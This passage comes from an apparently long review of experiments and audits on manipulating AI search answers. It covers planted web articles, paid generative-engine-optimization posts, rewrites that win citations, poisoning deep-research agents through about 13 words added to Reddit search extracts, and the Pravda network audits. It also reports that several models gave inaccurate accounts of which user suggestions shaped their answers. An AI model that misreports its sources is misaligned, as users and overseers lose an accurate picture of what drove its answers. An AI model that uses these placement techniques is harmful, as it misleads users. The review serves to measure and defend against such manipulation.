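To test whether their results were a fluke, Liu and colleagues invented ten everyday topics, including a toy, a television show, a late-night soymilk stall and a bookstore. They published three articles on each topic, using the three sites that had done best in the main run, and asked every engine three questions a day for a week. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited an article or contained a marker. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker.

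The exception was a storage box for scents. The engines seem to have misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics, nor any of the three in the main run.

The gap between citation and marker rates was much smaller here than in the main run. A likely reason is that the markers were often what the user was asking for. Someone who asks about a soymilk stall wants its prices and opening hours, which were among the invented details, but an answer about a keyboard can leave out the wrist-pressure figure.

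Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 30.4% to 34.4% for the cite rate, which treats the 2,100 answers as independent. But the answers cover only ten topics, whose cite rates ranged from 0% for the storage box to 58.1% for the photography project. If each topic's rate is treated as one observation, the mean is 32.4%, the standard deviation is 16 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 21% to 44%. This wider interval is the relevant one for predicting the average cite rate of invented topics of this kind, and the rate for any single new topic could fall well outside it.

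A second live-web study found about as much variation between topics. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little or nothing. They made up 56 claims, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. One page cited an invented professor to explain why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always painted red. About 31% of the 504 answers cited the planted page, used its content without a link or listed it as a source. Differences between topics accounted for nearly 37% of the variation that remained after the statistical model adjusted for the engine, the wording and four other factors.

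Guerra and colleagues also come close to providing a control, which studies of invented topics usually leave implicit. They put 15 of their pages on new web addresses and never submitted them to a search engine. None of the 135 answers about those claims cited, used or listed the pages. If coincidental matches occurred in 3% of answers, and the answers were independent, the chance of finding none would be under 2%. The pickup rate also depended heavily on where the page was. Gemini picked up the planted content in 78.3% of answers when it was on an established website, compared with 14.3% when it was on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google.

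Of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted content, 26.8% included a warning or some expression of doubt, such as a remark that no official source confirmed it. Liu and colleagues' marker rate covers answers both with and without such warnings.

### Why contested topics are different

For an invented topic, the rate without the planted text is known in advance. On a contested topic, this is true only of the less interesting outcomes. Even for the programmer question, the cite rate and the marker rate start from about zero, because an engine cannot cite a page that does not exist and nobody else will quote "Nexus Workforce Analytics". The same cannot be assumed of the rate at which the engine reaches the planted conclusion.

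Liu and colleagues' opinion results show that new text can get into answers on a topic that is already widely discussed, but not whether it changes the advice. Their questions about whether AI will replace most junior programmers ended by asking for a final recommendation, but they measured only citations and markers and say that they did not evaluate persuasion. Suppose an engine already tells 60% of users that AI will replace most junior programmers. A new article arguing for that view could appear as a source in a fifth of the answers without changing the 60%. It could also raise the share to 65% through answers that contain no marker.

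Estimating that change requires comparable topics without a planted page. *User First Intelligence* (2026) studied a website that had published a page for every one of the 372 geographic codes in service, which left no codes for testing whether publishing a page had any effect. Comparing data voids with well-covered subjects is also difficult, according to Guerra and colleagues, because results vary so much between topics that the experiment would have to hold the topic as constant as possible.

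Run-to-run variation also matters more on contested topics than on invented ones. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that the citations of three AI search engines varied substantially between runs, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found Google's AI answers less stable than its ordinary results and more sensitive to small changes in wording. Mehri and colleagues recommend asking each question at least twice on each occasion to learn how much the answers differ when nothing has changed. An auditor using an invented topic can be less careful about measuring this variation, because it will not produce the number of a white paper that nobody else has heard of.

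Such experiments also can't ethically cover every subject. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety so that their invented topics would not hurt anyone. Real influence campaigns mostly target such subjects, and engines may search and answer differently on them.

### Taking the articles down

If planted text causes an answer, removing the text should eventually change the answer back. Removal is therefore a second test, and it could also work for topics where the starting rate is unknown. Liu and colleagues kept questioning the engines about the three original topics for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after the day 11 measurements.

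Before the deletion, the engines had responded at different speeds. Doubao cited the protocol on the first day, while citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over days 3 to 5. Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, never cited the protocol but cited the other two topics on day 1. By day 10, Doubao's five daily answers about the protocol contained 34 links to the study's articles, or about seven per answer.

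Citations fell after the deletion but did not disappear. By day 12, the opinion articles were no longer cited. Doubao kept citing the deleted protocol articles through day 15, and citations of the keyboard moved from Qwen to Yuanbao and Doubao. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining citations to stored copies and outdated search indexes.

The fall in citations may not be due to deletion. All the articles came down at once, leaving none online for comparison, and engines that prefer fresh pages might have dropped two-week-old articles anyway. The remaining citations are not evidence against an effect of deletion either, because the engines could evidently still retrieve the text. Deleting all the articles on a random half of the topics would have separated the effect of deletion from that of ageing. The observation period would also have to be longer than the life of the stored copies,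 which for Doubao was at least four days.

### Where the articles are and how many there are

Two further experiments asked whether the choice of website matters and whether more articles lead to more citations.

Liu and colleagues chose five real but little-discussed travel destinations and wrote two articles about each, with the same structure and length but conflicting claims. They published one on a site that AI engines often cite and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or marker. If the site made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 32.

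The researchers then added articles on the rarely cited sites to see how many it took to get a citation. It took 20 in the best case, while in the worst, a self-hosted blog, 40 articles produced no citations within a week.

The articles probably differed in stance as well as site. Liu and colleagues say that they counterbalanced the stances, which should have spread favourable and unfavourable articles over both kinds of site. But in the marker lists in their appendix, the often-cited site has the more favourable claims in all five pairs. For one destination, its article mentioned cheap sturgeon and a photogenic lighthouse, while the article on the other site mentioned petroleum pollution. An engine that used favourable travel writing more often would produce the same result in all five pairs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully cross stance, topic and site. The site still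 likely matters a good deal, given the blog's 40 failures and the results from Guerra and colleagues' pages on new web addresses.

The volume experiment used six invented military and medical technologies, with 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles about them, all on the same website. The engines' answers linked to these articles 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 times, respectively. Liu and colleagues point out that they cannot attribute the increase to the number of articles, because each number was tested with a different topic at a different time. They chose this design because adding articles to one topic over time would have confounded the number of articles with the time the engines had to find them.

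Six unrelated results would fall into rising order only once in 720 times, so something probably did increase with the number of articles. But the number of links, which rose more than fivefold, exaggerates the increase. Asking ten engines five questions each produces 50 answers per topic. With one article, the 24 links came from 24 different answers. With 20 articles, one answer can contain many links, and at most 35 answers can have cited any of the articles, because three of the engines cited none. The number of answers with a link, which is the relevant figure for a user who reads one answer, therefore cannot have risen by as much as half.

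Researchers could remove the problem that Liu and colleagues describe by randomly assigning several topics to each article count and publishing all the articles on the same day. This would require far more writing and put far more invented text on the web.

### A $14 purchase

Companies sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization. Liu and colleagues placed one order, for $14, to follow it from payment to AI answer. They asked a Chinese vendor to promote "PedoSAT", an imaging technique that doesn't exist, after confirming that neither the ten AI engines nor three ordinary search engines had any information about it. Twenty-eight minutes after the payment, 13 posts had appeared on five websites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details from it.

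The purchase shows that a paid post reached an AI answer, because nothing else could have supplied those details. Liu and colleagues present it as a case study of one order, so it does not give the vendor's success rate. It also does not show what the vendor added, because Doubao had cited the researchers' own protocol article on its first day without any payment. To find out whether the $14 was well spent, a customer would have to compare the vendor's posts with posts of their own.

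### The card-game champion

The best-known examples of planted content from 2026 were much simpler. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes how he invented a world championship title for himself in 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered a web address for about $12, posted a press release there about his victory, and added a paragraph citing it to the game's Wikipedia article. He then asked a few chatbots who the champion was, and several named him.

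Without the planted content, a chatbot would almost never name the invented champion, so one answer that gives the name is enough to show that a chatbot can accept such thin evidence. The two sources that appeared to confirm each other both came from the same man.

Stoner's test cannot show how often chatbots repeat planted claims. He asked one question, which assumed that a champion existed, and he does not report how many answers he got or any check before he planted the claim. Even if he had asked three chatbots once each and all three had named him, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from 29% to 100%. People also write up the planted claims that work, so readers never hear about the failures, which are needed to calculate a rate.

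It is also impossible to tell from a single plant which part of it changed the AI systems' answers. Stoner considers the Wikipedia edit important because it lent his website credibility. In SEJeff's discussion thread *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, the programmer Simon Willison replied that he had succeeded without one. In 2024 he had named a whale "Teresa T" in a blog entry and a video caption, and for a few weeks chatbots that could search the web gave that name. His success suggests that a Wikipedia edit is not always necessary, but a randomised comparison is needed to find out whether it helps.

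*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a technology journalist who published an article ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating reporters. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. When the journalist updated the article to say it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This came a little closer to an experiment because he changed one feature of the page and left the rest alone, but without repeated questions it is hard to tell the effect from ordinary variation.

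Training can't explain the hot-dog answers, despite Schneier's title, because no developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day. The cause is less clear for the card game. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language models* (2026) reported it as a poisoning of the models, while Stoner says he was aiming at what they retrieve from the web. But his Wikipedia paragraph had been online since early 2025, long enough for newer models to have learned the claim in training. Asking the same chatbots with web search switched off would have helped show whether the claim came from training or from the web. It is too late to repeat the experiment with the same champion, because searches for him now also return articles about the hoax.

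## Changing the retrieved documents while holding the question fixed

An experimenter can run the answering model directly and control what it reads, without publishing pages on the live web. The experimenter saves a question and the documents a search returned for it, then deletes, edits, moves or adds one document and has the model answer again. Any difference in the answers beyond chance variation comes from that one change. The drawback is that most of these experiments measure only how a document affects the answer once it has been retrieved.

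### Rewriting pages to win citations

Research on generative engine optimization began with this design. Aggarwal and colleagues built a set of 10,000 questions and tested the effect of rewriting one of five search results. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, such as adding statistics or adopting a more authoritative tone, and had GPT-3.5 answer each test question five times. They measured the rewritten page's share of the answer's text, which can rise even if the page doesn't appear any earlier in the answer.

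*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page made the model cite it sooner, using about 1,900 questions in six areas, including shopping, video games and news. Rewriting produced a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of 54 cases with GPT-4o-mini and in none with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best technique for retail products was to put a summary written for language models at the top of the description. It moved 26.2% of products up, moved 12.8% down and left the rest in place, for an average gain of about a third of a place. Putting a product's unaltered description first in the list of documents moved its citation up by 2.77 places.

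Even the techniques that worked did less as more sellers used them. When Puerto and colleagues raised the share of adopters from one document in ten to all ten, the average gain per adopter fell towards zero. Much of that is arithmetic, because not everyone in a list can move up at once. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do better by training a model to look at the competing pages before choosing a combination of 15 techniques. With five pages per question and no competitor optimizing, this raised a page's share of the answer from an even 20% to 32.6%, compared with 23.4% for the best single technique. The advantage shrank as competitors started optimizing too, but more slowly than for the other methods. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) found that sellers who try to manipulate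 the model outright all lose visibility when several do it at once.

A more recent experiment found much larger effects. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six pages for each brand's product, one with an ordinary description and five with descriptions rewritten by competing methods. The pages listed identical specifications and nearly identical prices. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of all six pages and asked for a ranking. A method called CORE, which revises text according to how a model ranked earlier drafts, took first place for 66% to 76% of the brands, depending on the engine, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

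Two features of the design favoured CORE. The products differed almost only in their text, so the ranking depended mainly on the text. The researchers had also used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve the CORE descriptions that were not yet winning. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text without web access, ranked CORE last on average and most often ranked the original first. Kong and colleagues also ran an automated check on the numbers in the descriptions. It flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method for figures that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them.

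### Swapping two pages that support the same fact

Puerto and colleagues' result suggests that a page's position in the list matters more than its wording. Citation counts from real searches seem consistent with this, since engines cite the top results far more often. But search engines try to put the most useful pages at the top, and a model might cite those pages wherever they appeared in the list.

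Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, separated the two explanations. They gave a GPT-5.4 agent a search tool and 130 everyday questions on topics such as travel, health and personal finance. The agent completed 129 of them, ran 346 searches with five results each, and cited a median of six documents per answer. Selvam and Ghosh saved every message. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared in first place and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth.

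They then looked for pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact, so that the model could properly have cited either. A second model, which saw neither the ranks nor the answers, judged whether the documents supported the fact and had to supply an exact quotation. This left 113 pairs, one per question, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of them. In each pair, a procedure that ignored the citations picked one document as the target.

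For each pair, Selvam and Ghosh rebuilt the saved conversation with the target either above or below its partner, left the other documents unchanged, and had the model write the final answer again. They also presented the target's content either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. Combining the two changes gave four versions of each of the 113 conversations, for a total of 452 answers.

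Putting the target above its partner raised the target's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 14.9. The result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Selvam and Ghosh had set aside another 56 pairs to check the finding, and in those the estimated effect was exactly zero, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4.

Comparing the swap effect with the 42.3-point gap is a little unfair, because that gap is between first and fifth place, while the average swap moved a document only two places. In the main experiment, ten pairs exchanged first and fifth place, and the effect was 30 points, with an interval from 0 to 60. Nine such pairs in the second set showed no effect. Moving up to first place could therefore still give a document a sizeable advantage, but the citation rates of top-ranked pages don't show how large it would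 be.

Other experiments have found that order matters a lot. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reports 252,000 trials on six models, with two documents in each trial. Relevance and position had the most influence on which document the model cited first. All three researchers work for Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out their advice internally. In Kong and colleagues' contest, CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT was 73.8% with the addresses in one order and 93.8% with the order reversed. Selvam and Ghosh's result probably differs because they measured whether the model cited a document at all, in answers with room for about six, whereas these experiments measure which document comes first.

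Changing the layout had a clearer effect, but only on credit. With headings and lists, the target received 0.50 more citations per answer than with prose (interval 0.20 to 0.84), on top of an average of about 2.7. One pair was two US State Department pages explaining that some countries require six months of passport validity. The model never cited the target in prose but cited it three or four times with headings and lists. The model cited the other page in every version.

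Across all pairs, however, the chance that the model cited the target at all rose by only 4.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The answers were also about as likely to state the facts shared by the two pages under either layout of the target. A publisher tracking citations would have recorded a success, even though users read much the same information.

### How much of the difference is chance

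To measure how much answers vary when nothing is changed, Selvam and Ghosh had the model write 120 of the answers a second time from identical input. In 15% of cases, only one of the two answers cited the target. The number of citations to the target differed in 38%. The temperature was 0.2, which keeps a model fairly close to its most likely wording.

The repeated answers also show how much of the variation in measured effects was random. If e₁ and e₂ are the effects measured for the same question in the two rounds, the variance due to random generation is

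σ² = average of (e₁ − e₂)² ÷ 2

The effects from a single round had a total variance of 0.112. Random generation accounted for 0.050 of this, or 45%, and real differences between questions accounted for the remaining 0.062.

Generating each answer k times divides the random part of the variance by k. Using four answers per question instead of one lowers the total variance from 0.112 to about 0.075, a reduction of a third for four times as many answers. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance of the average effect with only twice as many answers. An auditor who wants an average should therefore usually add questions before repeats, but measuring the effect on a particular question requires repeating it. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the average effect of layout on citations barely changed between rounds (0.54 and 0.55), while the effects for individual questions agreed poorly.

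*Ask Again* (2026) likewise recommends using many prompts in before-and-after tests. Its data also show that answers can list different items even when the sources and search query are the same.

### Adding a sentence to a search result

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources, on text that a stranger could plausibly plant. They used the open systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink and 176 questions about 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. For each system and topic, they identified the user-written page, often a Reddit thread, that the searches returned most often.

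They then put a program between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words to the short extract that accompanies the link. The words recommended a product or business that did not exist. If the search did not return the page, the program did nothing.

| System | Runs in which a search returned the page | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Reports naming it, runs in which the page came up |
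|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

No report named the invented entity unless the page had been retrieved, so the rates in the third column are increases from zero. Each is the product of the other two (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). Across all runs, agents named the entity in 22% to 37% of reports. The paper's abstract says that agents cited the planted content in 38–51% of reports, but that range is the mention rate for runs in which the page was retrieved. Getting the page cited was again easier than getting the entity named. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it was retrieved, but named the entity in only about half of those runs.

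Surrounding the planted text with more genuine text did little to protect the agents. Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of entire Reddit threads, using three pages per topic, so the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The reports still named the entity in 30% to 53% of the runs in which one of the pages came up. The topic mattered more than the amount of surrounding text. In the 13-word test, STORM recommended the invented roadside-assistance service every time its page came up, but never the invented cryptocurrency.

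Unlike the researchers who published invented articles on the live web, Zhang and colleagues posted nothing. Posting such content, they write, "would pollute the public information environment, which we consider ethically unacceptable." They therefore could not test OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, which search on the companies' own servers.

A real attacker would also need moderators to leave the comment up, the search engine to index it, and the extract to include the planted words, all of which the offline experiment assumed. The 404 Media headline *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* therefore goes further than the experiment. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current products may behave differently. Moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements did report such attempts after an early draft appeared. The researchers then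 simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist.

### Scoring documents by deletion

Experimenters can also measure a document's influence without generating new answers. They keep the answer the model gave and calculate how probable the model finds it with and without the document. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the leave-one-out score of document i as

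score(i) = log p(answer | question, all documents) − log p(answer | question, all documents except i)

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on Sundays, and the model answers "ten o'clock" after reading the museum's own page and a history of the building. With both documents, the model gives this answer a probability of 0.60. Without the museum's page, the probability drops to 0.03, so the page's score is ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. Without the history, the probability drops to 0.59, so the history's score is about 0.02.

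Suppose we add a travel guide that gives the same opening time, and the probability with all three documents is still 0.60. Deleting either the museum's page or the guide lowers it only to 0.58, because the other still supplies the answer, so each now scores 0.03. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.03 again, which gives them a joint score of 3.0. Two documents that together determine the answer can therefore each look irrelevant when deleted separately.

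A score near zero is correct if the auditor wants to know the effect of the museum's page alone, since the answer would hardly have changed without it. But one person may have planted both documents, as the card-game champion did with his website and his Wikipedia paragraph. To measure that person's effect, the auditor should delete both documents together, since neither would exist without that person. Redundant training documents cause the same problem and are harder to spot.

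Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common alternative. They average a document's contribution over every order in which one could add the documents. If the history contributes nothing, the museum's page and the guide each get 1.5, half of the joint effect. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a page's share is not its lift. The full calculation also takes much more computation, because ten documents form 1,024 subsets, while leave-one-out needs only 11 calculations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the full calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents, and notes that documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses the full calculation as the standard for judging approximations that need less computation.

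Deletion can identify useful passages in cases where simpler measures fail. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with scores based on how closely a document's words or meaning match the question. Both kinds of score easily picked out the useful passages when the other passages were about unrelated subjects. When the other passages were on the same subject but lacked the answer, the similarity scores did no better than guessing, while deletion worked almost as well as before. An analyst who uses similarity to infer influence may therefore be measuring little more than a shared topic.

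Deletion scores also shrink as the model reads more documents. *The Laws of Context Allocation* estimates an elasticity of −0.68, so doubling the number of documents cuts the attribution to each by about 38%. Scores from an answer based on five pages are therefore not comparable with scores from one based on 20.

A deletion score holds the answer fixed, so it applies to only one wording. Removing a page might make that wording much less likely while the model still recommends the same product in other words. The experimenter therefore has to generate new answers to find out whether the recommendation changes. Outsiders usually have to do this anyway, because they lack the model's probabilities for each word, which are needed to calculate the score.

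### Asking the model what it used

Asking the model which information affected its answer would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the effect of deleting the information. They gave eleven frontier models questions from trivia and common-misconception tests, along with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end by naming any information it had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and had the model answer four more times.

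The researchers counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model did not give that answer when the suggestion was present, or gave it in at least three of the four runs without the suggestion. They left out the remaining cases. Labels based on four runs are somewhat noisy. If a suggestion has no effect and the model gives that answer half the time anyway, the suggestion will still count as influential in about 16% of cases.

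Zhou and colleagues scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of how often it acknowledged suggestions that influenced its answer and how often it correctly left out those that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also claimed to have relied on 65% of the suggestions that made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and claiming to have relied on 23% of the others.

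The researchers also trained four smaller open models on examples in which the final statement matched the result of the deletion test. This raised the balanced accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning left the balanced accuracy of its final statement at 0.50, so the user would still not have learned of the influence.

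The frontier models were tested only on users' suggestions, and they may report differently on web pages. The training results give little reason to assume that accuracy on one kind of source carries over to another. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on users' suggestions alone, its accuracy on information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even for models given the full training, they recommend also rerunning the model without each piece of information in high-stakes settings.

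## Studies without random assignment: the Pravda network and a website's ChatGPT traffic

The best-known dispute about planted content concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites, and publish nothing original. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested in early 2025 that the network's real audience was AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Researchers have since audited what chatbots say about the network's claims, but none could randomly assign which claims the network published.

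### Two audits of the same network

The case that the network succeeded rests mainly on *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard's analysts chose 15 false claims the network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each claim in three ways. They asked about the claim neutrally, asked a question that assumed it was true, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% did neither.

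Those percentages mean that 151 answers repeated a claim. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing false claims, and some of those were debunks. At least 95 of the 151 repetitions, or 63%, therefore came without such a link. (Two of the chatbots never give sources, which accounts for some of them.)

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through the ordinary web interfaces. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known false claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these,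 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Separately, 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support the claim.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers, while almost all the links to Pravda were in Copilot's answers. Ranking the chatbots by how often they cited the network would therefore not have shown which one supported the claims most often. Gemini was also the least consistent. Its answers to the same question disagreed on whether to support the claim about 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the others. NewsGuard collected a single answer per question, which is a noisy measure of what Gemini tells users.

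Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it also urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. A third of NewsGuard's questions were designed to elicit misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, which is fair. Their criticism that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation is less fair, because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunks. The two audits' results are much closer for links to the network, which appeared in 12% and 8% of answers.

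Neither 33% nor 5% is a lift. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Some of them might have accepted it without any Pravda article, because the question took it for granted. Asking similar questions about false claims that nobody had published would have shown how often that happens. NewsGuard also concedes that blocking the Pravda sites would leave the same falsehoods available from the original sources. The network could therefore be responsible for little of the 33%, even if Russian propaganda as a whole were responsible for most of it.

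### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues offer a different explanation. In a data void, where reliable sources have published little or nothing, a chatbot that searches the web has to use whatever it finds. It may cite a Pravda site even if nobody aimed the article at chatbots. All 34 links to the network in their audit appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions, while the 96 answers about well-known claims contained none. They argue that if flooding the web had changed chatbots' answers in general, links to the network should have appeared for every kind of question.

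This evidence helps show where users are likely to meet the network's articles. Someone who asks about a well-covered event will probably not see one, and Alyukov and colleagues are right that publishing reliable information on neglected subjects would help. But the evidence doesn't show that missing coverage is why the articles appear. The researchers' five questions based on Pravda stories were about neglected subjects, but they also closely matched the text of those stories, and a search engine favours a close match even when other sources exist. The comparison also used only three well-known claims. Finally, links can only reveal influence through search, because propaganda in the training data, which the next section covers, would leave no links.

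A data void and a deliberate plant can also both affect the same answer. Liu and colleagues' planted articles did best on invented topics, which were data voids by design. An engine uses such a page because little else covers the topic, and the page then determines what the answer says. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a good argument about the network's intentions, but a page copied without any plan can still change an answer.

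Intentions are also easier to document than effects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes how an advertising firm used nearly a million dollars of Israeli government money to build a website for a fake US think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days. *The Guardian* reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to argue for Israel, but none of this shows whether any chatbot's answers changed.

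To separate the two explanations, a study has to vary the planted text and the reliable coverage independently. The figures in this table are invented and show the share of answers that repeat a false claim.

| | Claim nowhere online | Claim on Russian state media | Claim also on Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable coverage | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| Reliable coverage | 1% | 2% | 3% |

With these numbers, the network adds 10 percentage points in a data void, and Russian propaganda as a whole adds 26. Reliable coverage would cut the rate from 30% to 3%. The propaganda would change answers, as NewsGuard says, but mainly where better sources are missing, as Alyukov and colleagues say. If the last two columns were the same, copying the articles onto Pravda sites would have had no effect.

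A search company could fill in much of this table by withholding pages at random, as in the ghost-ad design. Outsiders cannot take Pravda articles down, but they could fill a random half of the voids with accurate articles and compare the answers. To measure the effect of training on the network's articles, a developer would need two models that differ only in whether their data included them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the network's domains, which would be one of the two models needed.

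### Later audits and a removal test

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, includes a small test in which researchers put questions to Claude Sonnet 5 with and without a blocklist of 191 websites linked to hostile states. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the claim in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other. One possible reason is that other sites carried the same claims, as NewsGuard had warned.

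The sample is too small to show whether the list made a difference. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of −14 to 31 points around that 9-point difference, so the list could have had a substantial effect in either direction. But this is the right kind of comparison, and repeating it with several hundred questions would take relatively few resources.

The main part of the same audit found a far higher rate than the earlier ones. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. However, GDI had built the questions from known data voids, and its count of repeated claims included answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral in about 34% (48% of those that repeated it). Answers to the same question also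 varied by chance. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes found no evidence for it and sometimes stated it as fact.

The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers Demos collected from five models supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them. Comparing these audits can't establish whether chatbots have become worse since 2025, because each used different claims, questions and scoring rules.

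### A voter guide written for chatbots

People have drawn similar conclusions from citation shares in American politics. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website run by one man, Ben Torres Ezrick. He uses AI agents to compile profiles of candidates and wanted chatbots to read them. The *Washington Post* asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide to the November 2026 elections, using an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

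In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026), Werdmuller concludes that the site gives Ezrick "outsize influence" on what voters learn. The 75% figure does not establish that, because a voter guide consists largely of races, names and stated positions, much of which is available elsewhere. If Copilot would have found the same names on another site, the Ballot Brief changed only the link under the answer.

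The site's influence would show where its content differs from what the chatbot would otherwise have used, such as in its mistakes. The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this. Because the error is unusual, Copilot's answer probably drew on the site, directly or through a copy. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, say that the chatbots' errors often resulted from citing sites with incorrect information. Counting the errors in the guides that also appeared on the Ballot Brief, but not on other sites, would give a rough idea of how much harm it did.

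After the *Post*'s reporters shared their results with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT answers citing the Ballot Brief dropped suddenly to 4%. At about the same time, Ballotpedia, an established election site with roughly 90 staff, fixed faulty security settings that had been blocking ChatGPT. Either this fix or action by OpenAI could explain the drop. The block had created a data void for ChatGPT, which a site built to attract chatbots could fill. Copilot's 75% suggests that the block was not the whole explanation, unless it kept Copilot out too. Meanwhile, Claude, which had first relied on nonprofit voter guides, started citing the Ballot Brief frequently.

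### One website's visits from ChatGPT

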